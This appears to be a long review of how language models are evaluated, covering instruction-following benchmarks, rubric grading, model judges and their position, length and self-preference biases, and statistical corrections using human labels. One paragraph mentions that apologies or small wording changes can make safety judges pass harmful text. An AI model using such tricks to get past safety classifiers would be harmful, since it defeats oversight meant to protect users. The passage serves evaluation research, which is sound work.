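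The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks. Across all 14, the average pass rate was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, 20.5% for those with two and 12.5% for those with three. The constraint-level rate stayed between 33% and 40%, so the pass rate fell because each added constraint gave the model another chance to fail, not because it made the others harder to meet. If the failures had been independent, the pass rate with three constraints would have been about 5%. Most of the difference is probably because some constraints are much easier than others and the filter removed combinations that the strong model never managed.

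The length of the conversation had no detectable effect, and models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last. Xu, Chen and colleagues note that another study found a decline over 50 turns. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. This makes the overall ranking hard to interpret, because the commercial models reasoned during the test and most of the open ones did not.

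### Rubrics for everything else

When a program cannot check an instruction, evaluators usually break it down into a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "keeps the persona of a tour guide". A model judge then checks each one. Narrow questions make judging much easier. In *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of multi-turn conversation, model judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when given a specific yes-or-no question, compared with 36% when given only the conversation.

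For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each. The prompts cover single complex requests, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and system prompts (standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message). A response passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%.

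| Type of instruction | Prompts | Average criteria | GPT-5 pass rate | Implied rate per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complex request | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 98% |
| Carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 95% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 97% |

The last column is an estimate of how often GPT-5 meets each criterion, calculated from the pass rate by assuming that its failures are independent and every rubric has the average length. By this rough measure, system prompts have the lowest pass rate partly because their rubrics are the longest, and instructions from earlier turns are the hardest to follow.

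The experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so the test is deliberately harder than ordinary use. These figures therefore do not measure how often GPT-5 disappoints real users.

Xu, Chen and colleagues also have a set of 1,471 tasks with rubrics. Models met 90.6% of the individual criteria but passed only 53% to 76.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but it had an advantage because it wrote the conversations and the rubrics, was one of the three judges, and had solved every task that the filter kept. Replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by about seven points on average but hardly changed the ranking. Scores from different years are therefore difficult to compare when the judges have changed. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) used new judges for three older rubric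 tests because OpenAI had withdrawn the original judges.

Scores also depend on which part of the response an instruction applies to. In some tasks, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draft documents in which each constraint applied to one section, such as a requirement to write that section in German. Other tasks had no outline, and every constraint applied to the whole text. The score is the weighted share of constraints met, which is much more lenient than a pass rate. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the tasks with sections and 0.71 on those without.

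GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, scored 0.59 with sections and 0.71 without them, where Claude Fable 5 scored 0.65. Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of constraints does not explain why the commercial models did worse on whole documents. Until someone explains this, the whole-document scores are doubtful evidence about which models follow instructions best.

### Asking a model not to reason aloud

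Some instructions are simple to state and check, but models still fail to follow them. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, told six models to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning". They also switched off each model's separate thinking mode, or set it to the minimum where that was not possible. They looked for reasoning in the text around the answer. A sentence such as "The answer is 50" did not count as reasoning, but a single step of calculation did. GPT-5.5 classified the text without being told which model had written it, and its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

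The table shows how often the responses contained visible reasoning.

| Type of question | Thinking mode off | Also told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Only the last column measures failure to follow instructions, because the middle column shows results without an instruction to leave out reasoning. When given that instruction, the models nearly always left out their reasoning on yes-or-no questions but usually included it on open-ended ones.

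The type of answer requested affects how often a model reasons visibly, even when the underlying question is the same. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice mathematics questions and rewritten versions of them, with its thinking mode off but no instruction against reasoning. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its answers to the original questions, 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and 90% when the model had to produce the answer itself.

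Telling models not to work through the problem lowered accuracy on the open-ended questions by about 15 percentage points on average in the five models whose thinking mode could be switched off. Lei and colleagues also made four models answer immediately by starting their responses with "The answer is". Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33%. A model that works through a sum after being told not to is more likely to be right, but an adherence score measures only whether it followed the instruction.

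### Obedient and wrong

A response can also pass the check with wrong facts. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and where and when, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. A response that gave Thomas Edison, Paris and 1901 would get the same score, because the program only counts words.

*MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests 11 models on programming tasks over several turns, reports a strong positive correlation across models between following instructions and writing code that works, though general ability could explain this. Every model satisfied all the instructions about how to work less often than it met all the functional requirements, so a test that only runs the finished code would miss many failures to follow instructions.

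A model trained to follow instructions can still get most answers wrong. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on constraints alone, without the usual chatbot training. It scored 53.7% on the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, higher than GPT-4.1, but solved only 15% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A high adherence score is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are right, particularly if its developer trained it on similar constraints.

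Some tests add minimum standards for the rest of the response. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives a response zero if it is incoherent or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets. Goldstein and colleagues include criteria for what each section should cover, and say that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful document would score close to zero. These measures catch empty responses but may miss false ones. For example, one of Goldstein and colleagues' criteria requires the origins of the Ice Hockey World Championships, going back to the first official tournament. A judge that does not know the date of that tournament could accept a paragraph that gets it wrong.

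### Conflicts and refusals

Sometimes no response can satisfy every instruction well. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a recipe for tiramisu that uses no word more than once. A model can write a usable recipe that repeats words, or obey the constraint and write a bad recipe, and the prompt doesn't specify which is better. To avoid such cases, they checked their prompts by hand and removed any where a model could fulfil either the request or the constraint but not both. Xu, Chen and colleagues similarly never combine certain constraints. This makes scoring fair, but these tests then reveal little about how models handle the conflicting demands that real users make.

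Constraint checks also score refusals regardless of whether the model was right to refuse. Suppose a user asks for instructions for making a poison, in fewer than 100 words and without commas. The reply "I can't help with that" meets both constraints and gets full marks. If the user had asked for five bullet points instead, the same reply would get zero. Refusing a harmful request is not a failure of quality, so an evaluator needs some standard besides the user's prompt.

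### Checking a model against its developer's rules

Developers' published rules can provide that standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes when and how the company's models should refuse. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' rules, using a model from the same developer as the judge. They call agreement between the rules, the model's responses and the judge's verdicts "three-way consistency", and argue that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged by the developer's own model.

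One study split the rules three developers set for their models into 118 statements, such as "be rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 then wrote scenarios and prompts to test each statement, for example one in which a student who has failed an exam asks for encouragement. The test has 20 prompts per statement. Each developer's model answered the prompts for its own developer's rules and then judged whether each answer complied. The consistency score was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

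These scores do not show which developer's models behave best. Each developer had different rules, and Google's were written in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts to produce a mixture of compliant and non-compliant responses, so the scores are not estimates of how often models break the rules in normal use. They used GPT-4.1's own responses to guide the search for prompts, which may have made the test harder for OpenAI's models. A model that misinterprets a rule could break it and then judge its own response compliant, although scores averaged over judges from all three developers were similar. The models tested are now old, and OpenAI has since published its own test of adherence to the Model Spec.

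The method works best when a rule is specific. Under OpenAI's rules, refusals should be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT-4.1 generally complied, while most other models gave longer refusals that often included judgemental comments. Claude models did poorly on this rule, although they followed OpenAI's rules as a whole better than OpenAI's own models did.

A low score can also mean that the rule is badly written. Another OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. In one test, the judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it.

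*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) introduces VeriSpec, a method that uses a language model to search a specification for statements that require incompatible behaviour. People then check what it finds. If two rules conflict, a model cannot follow both, so its adherence score will be lower however well it behaves.

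## How reliable are models as judges?

Rubric scores are only as reliable as the judge's verdicts, and so are judges' scores for essays, advice and other open-ended answers.

### Three designs

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways to use a model as a judge, all of which evaluators still use. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score, for example out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a solution to compare the answer with.

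The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Ranking 32 models this way takes 496 comparisons per question, or 992 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while single-answer grading takes 32 scores. But single scores can miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to change more than pairwise results when the judge is replaced.

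The two designs can also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its pairwise choices on 23% of pairs. Some conflicts come from coarse scores, because two answers that both get 4 out of 5 count as a conflict if the judge prefers one of them. *TrustJudge* therefore uses a finer scale and averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. An answer given a 60% probability of a 4 and 40% of a 5 averages 4.4, while one given 90% of a 4 and 10% of a 3 averages 3.9, although the judge would most likely write "4" for both. The full method cut the conflicts to 15% of pairs.

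### Over 80% agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues tested models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

The 85% agreement figure excludes comparisons that either side called a tie and those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which leaves 859 of 1,343. Across all 1,343, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while random choices would give 33%. GPT-4 therefore predicted a person's vote about as well as another person did, but neither predicted close calls well. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the chatbots, from about 70%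 for similar ones to nearly 100% for those far apart.

### Allowing for chance

Raw agreement can mislead because two raters will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept using the labels as often as before but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a person and a judge sort answers into "good" and "bad" and agree on 85% of them:

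| How often each says "good" | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 | 0.03/0.18 = 0.17 |

In the second case, a judge that called every answer good would have a kappa of zero, even though it would agree with the person 90% of the time, more often than the judge that read the answers.

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues reported that kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement for all 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. They concluded that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart.

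Chance alone cannot explain such a large gap between agreement and kappa. The two figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply a chance agreement of 69%. If "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.77. The two figures probably cover different items, because the agreement figure excludes items that people called ties and kappa seems to include them. The 2023 results support this explanation. With ties included, 66% agreement and 33% chance agreement give a kappa of 0.49, close to what Norman and colleagues found for their best judges. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points, and chance agreement of 50% would produce a gap of about 9. Kappa is still the better measure, but much of the gap on MT-Bench comes from excluding the hardest items from the agreement figure but not from kappa.

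### Preference and correctness

The ranking of the judges changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench, which records which answer people preferred, and 20th on JudgeBench, which records which answer is correct. The table shows kappa on both benchmarks for five of the judges. The last two columns show how stable each judge's verdicts were on JudgeBench when it repeated a comparison (1 is perfect) and how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

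| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Stability on repeats | Changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 37% |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges have a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51, so a small difference can move a judge several places in the ranking. On JudgeBench, kappa ranges from 0.27 to 0.88. With ties excluded, Llama 3.3 70B matched people's preferences on MT-Bench 84% of the time, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Llama picked the correct answer on only 66% of JudgeBench items, compared with 96% for Opus. A good score on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer.

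Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering, so GPT-5.4 and several others might do better in ordinary use.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues studied when judges can recognise correct answers. People marked 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. Some of the questions come from a new finance benchmark, and one question in the dataset asks for a comparison of three ways to report a company's stake in another. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, reports that judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves.

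A judge's high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on questions it can't answer itself. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a test. If it grades 95% of responses to those questions correctly but only 60% of responses to the rest, its overall accuracy is 88%. The 60% is the relevant figure for an evaluator who needs a judge because the questions are too hard to label.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a reference answer written by a person. According to the summary, good references greatly improved the judge's agreement with the human graders. However, these references are labels, so an evaluation that uses them is no longer label-free.

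A judge can also write its own reference. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 10 mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. When told to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6 trials, often by repeating the mistake in the answer it was grading. When it first solved the problem without seeing the answers and then used its solution as a reference, it failed in 3 trials.

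This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct answers and accept answers that make the same mistake. The same would happen with a faulty reference written by a person.

Models may also be unreliable judges in specialised subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on a Polish legal qualifying exam. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

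The best judges' results on JudgeBench show that strong models can grade correctness well when the questions are within their ability. Grading becomes difficult again on questions that the strongest models get wrong.

### Position bias

Early model judges had a strong position bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1 did so for only 24%, because it usually chose whichever answer came first.

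The best current judges do much better, as the table above shows, but improvement is uneven. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places on LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This stops the bias from favouring either model, but the evaluator gets no winner from those comparisons.

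Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. The highest score, 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, is hard to reconcile with their finding that swapping the answers changed only 18.9% of this judge's verdicts on MT-Bench. If the judge always picks a winner, that change rate can move the first answer's share from 0.5 by at most half of 18.9%, or 0.095. Ties or a different scale might explain the discrepancy. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret than the position-bias score.

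### Length bias and self-preference

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. However, this doesn't separate length from quality, because an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation if longer answers are often better. Yang and colleagues tested length bias more directly by adding padding to answers in LLMBar, and they still found an effect. Their measure of length bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Length bias has therefore probably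 shrunk a great deal in stronger judges, but it hasn't disappeared.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It is hard to measure because a judge may rate its own answer higher simply because it is better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. But these two models also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers could not say whether the effect was real.

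Later work has found stronger evidence of self-preference. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) reviews studies in which judges inflated the scores of models from their own family. The bias can be worse when the model being judged was trained on data generated by the judge or a closely related model, a problem known as preference leakage.

Self-preference may arise partly because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will accept the wrong answer. This would explain why human-written references reduced self-preference in the study by Krumdick and colleagues. Evaluators often use judges from other developers as a precaution, although different models also share many errors. A few labels can correct some of the bias, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, using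 the judge with this correction cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

### Does the verdict change when it should?

Tests of position and length bias check whether a verdict stays the same when nothing important has changed, so a judge that called every answer good would pass them all. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) also tests whether verdicts change when they should.

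The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims, and three people decided, without knowing the purpose of each edit, whether it made the claim go further. For each of seven judges, the researchers set a cut-off so that at least 90% of the irrelevant edits left its verdict unchanged.

| Type of edit | Example | Verdict changed |
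|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Different formatting, tone or word order | 5.5% |
| Wider claim | "in this basin" becomes "in all basins" | 38.3% |
| Stronger claim | "may improve" becomes "substantially and consistently improves" | 26.2% |

On average, the judges changed their verdict for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so for 56%, and Llama 4 Scout for 9%. Removing a word such as "may" was the hardest change to detect, at 21%.

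These judges were mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. The strict cut-off also leaves out some changes that a judge detected but rated as minor. The results cover one kind of judgement, and a judge that misses overstated claims might still grade arithmetic well. Even so, all seven judges would have looked reliable in a test that used only irrelevant edits.

Chen and colleagues also examined the human labels that researchers use to validate judges. A simple program using only surface features, such as length and formatting, correctly predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges may therefore agree with people partly because both favour a certain style. But the better answers may also have really been longer and better formatted, and we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

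### Judging the judges by their coherence

If human labels are expensive and imperfect, evaluators could test judges without them. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues proposed checking whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. They took 650 questions with six answers each and, for each question, had every judge compare all 15 pairs of answers in both orders.

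Their first measure is the share of pairs for which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit one ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three answers fits its verdicts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25% when all six answers came from one model. GPT-5-Chat gave conflicting verdicts on 44% of pairs when judging answers from one model. This is a concern for anyone who uses a judge to choose between answers from the same model.

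The second measure adds little to the first. Conflicts on 25% of 15 pairs require at least 3.75 changes, and the reported average for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.08. Circular preferences therefore account for only about 0.3 changes per question, and most of the incoherence comes from swapping the order.

More coherent judges tended to be more accurate. Across 13 judges, the correlation between the share of conflicting pairs and the error rate against labels was 0.80 on LLMBar and 0.89 on a set of questions from RewardBench 2. The results of Norman and colleagues show a similar pattern. For their 17 judges with stability data, the correlation between the ranking by how rarely swapping changed verdicts on JudgeBench and the ranking by kappa is 0.89. Ranking the judges by stability on repeats instead gives a correlation of only 0.37, partly because repeats do not reveal position bias. As with forecasters,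 general ability probably explains some of the link between coherence and accuracy.

The method can still give a bad judge a perfect score. A judge that always prefers the first answer fails, because every verdict conflicts when the order changes. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders and ranks all six answers consistently, so it passes with no violations even if length has nothing to do with quality. A judge that always ranks answers from its own model family first can pass too. Coherence tests therefore give a minimum number of errors but no maximum, as consistency checks do for other models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, at least about 14% of verdicts are wrong, assuming that the answers have a true order of quality.

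Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students, who gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. The researchers take this as evidence that human judgement is not a reliable gold standard. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as any inconsistency in one person's verdicts. The figures for model judges cover only a single model's inconsistency with itself.

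### Are cheap verdicts worth having?

The main argument for using models as judges is that they cost less than human labellers. Feng and colleagues' test needs 19,500 verdicts per judge, which they estimate would cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model and about $82,000 with human labellers. They estimate that the human work would take 100 days, but their figures imply 100 days of round-the-clock work, or about 300 eight-hour working days. A stronger model would cost more, but still much less than human labellers. At the $5 per million tokens that Norman and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same material would cost less than $200, plus the cost of output.

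Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before establishing that the judges measure the right thing. Studies usually validate a judge by its correlation with human ratings, but those ratings may be unsound or measure something else. For example, the original raters for SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries, scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies asked judges to score one summary at a time, or to compare two, and used scales up to 3, 10 or 100. Some changed or omitted the definition of fluency.

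They also cite evidence that surface features can mislead judges that screen for harmful content. Adding an apology to an unsafe text could make a judge classify it as harmless, and in one study small wording changes made judges misclassify up to 100% of harmful outputs. A judge that is accurate on ordinary text can therefore fail badly when someone tries to fool it.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper that reviews other people's experiments, many of them on models now several generations old. Newer results address part of its criticism, since the best judges of early 2026 picked the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench items and rarely changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed. Its central objection still applies, because accuracy on one benchmark does not show that a judge will be accurate on another task. For example, Llama 3.3 70B looked as good as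 the leading judges at predicting preferences but was much worse at recognising correct answers.

Low cost is a good reason to use a model as a judge when comparing models of clearly different quality, where errors on single answers tend to average out. It is a much weaker reason when the models are close in quality, when the judge could not answer the questions itself, or when the models have been trained to get high scores from it.

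## How can a few labels correct a model judge?

A judge that is often wrong can still be useful if the evaluator knows how wrong it is. People label a small random sample of outputs, and the judge grades the same sample. The evaluator then uses the differences to adjust the judge's score on thousands of unlabelled outputs. This corrects the overall pass rate but not individual verdicts. It works whatever causes the errors, such as position bias, length bias or lack of knowledge.

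### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's outputs. It accepts 95% of good outputs and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good outputs, then

0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ) = 0.80

which gives θ = (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

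With these error rates, the raw score is too high for models whose true pass rate is below 86% and too low for models above it. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.5 points.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from labelled outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty this adds. They used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals. The 95% intervals contained the true figure 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

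The correction can fail completely when the sample contains few bad outputs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items models recommended were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, only three of the labelled items were missing from the catalogue. An error rate estimated from three items can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

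### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the error rates. It takes the judge's average over many outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labelled sample:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + (human average − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. On a further 200 outputs, humans pass 74% and the judge passes 81%. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate for the 10,000 outputs is 80 − 7 = 73%.

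The precision depends on how often the two disagree. If they disagree on 15% of the sample, or 30 outputs, the judge must have passed 22 that humans failed and failed 8 that humans passed. The difference between their verdicts then has a variance of 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.145, and the standard error is

√(0.145/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/10,000) = 0.027

or 2.7 points. Using the 200 human labels alone gives √(0.74 × 0.26/200), or 3.1 points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, so judging more outputs would hardly help.

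A tuned version, called PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled sample)

The best λ is smaller when the judge's verdicts are less closely related to the human ones, and a useless judge gets a weight of zero. Here λ is about 0.64. The table shows each method's result on the same data.

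| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 74% | 3.1 points |
| Error-rate correction | 72% | 4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73% | 2.7 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 73% | 2.5 points |

The error-rate correction does worse than ignoring the judge. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and doesn't use the fact that humans passed 74% of a random sample.

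Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats using labels alone. If the judge recognises good and bad outputs equally well, it must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences met this condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the error-rate correction for pass-or-fail verdicts.

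### How many labels can a judge save?

In the example, PPI++ makes 200 labels as informative as about 300. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt prove a general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's grades are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The multiplier is then at most two, however many outputs the judge grades.

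Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and three judges each agree with the truth on 900 of the answers:

| What the judge does | 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| Passes every answer | 100 |
| Catches 50 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones | 125 |
| Catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones | 180 |

All three judges have the same agreement rate, so that rate does not show how many labels a judge can save. The untuned method would not beat labels alone with any of them, because a judge that errs as often as the model does adds at least as much noise as it removes.

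The theorem assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that the evaluator chooses the labelled items at random, and that the estimate is unbiased. The method also treats the judge as a black box and doesn't model which questions are hard for it. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's success rate is most natural when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If checking is much easier, a judge can be more accurate than the model it grades, and the limit rises. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at best quadruple the effective number of labels.

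On MMLU and MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little and pushed the multiplier slightly above two for one more model.

Relying on a judge without labels is worse when the judge is weaker than the models it evaluates. Suppose several yes-or-no classifiers correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers as wrong, so its scores rank the classifiers in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

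### Certifying that a model is safe enough

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a test for this. The test starts by assuming that the model is not safe enough and certifies it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong.

The test uses the labelled sample to estimate how often the judge flags bad outputs and how often it flags good ones. It then converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flagged outputs, and lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

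In the example above, the judge flags 30 of the 52 bad outputs (58%) and 8 of the 148 good ones (5%). Suppose the limit on failures is 35%. A model exactly at the limit would have about 0.35 × 58% + 0.65 × 5%, or 24%, of its outputs flagged. Allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold for passing to 19%. The judge flags 20% of the 10,000 outputs, so the model fails the test. But the 200 human labels alone would be enough to certify it, because a failure rate of 26% in a sample of that size is clearly below 35%.

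Feng, Shen and colleagues give an exact condition for when the judge helps, and this judge doesn't meet it. In their experiments, their test did better than human labels alone when the judge was good, but prediction-powered methods usually did better still. They accept the weaker performance because their test shows how the judge's two error rates affect the result, which helps in choosing a judge. All the practical methods did worse than an ideal version of the test with known error rates.

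The test assumes that the human labels are correct, the judge is better than chance, and the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source. It keeps the risk of certifying an unsafe model at a chosen level, such as 5%, plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng, Shen and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because a random sample from a fairly safe model contains few failures.

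### Accepting some bias

In April 2026, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues proposed a method whose estimates may be biased, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. It finds the combination of failure rate and judge error rates that makes all the observed verdicts most likely (maximum likelihood), while restricting each error rate to a plausible range calculated from the labelled sample.

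For the judge that flagged 30 of 52 bad outputs, the range is about 50% to 65%. Because this is a 75% interval, it will quite often exclude the true rate and bias the result, but it also makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample. This reduction in variation matters most when labels are scarce.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A second version, which estimates the judge's error rates separately at different levels of confidence, lowered the error by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve.

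The evaluated models were small or old, such as Alpaca-7B. The theory also covers only fixed values for the judge's error rates, not ranges derived from the same labels as the estimate. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this gap but report that the method works well in practice.

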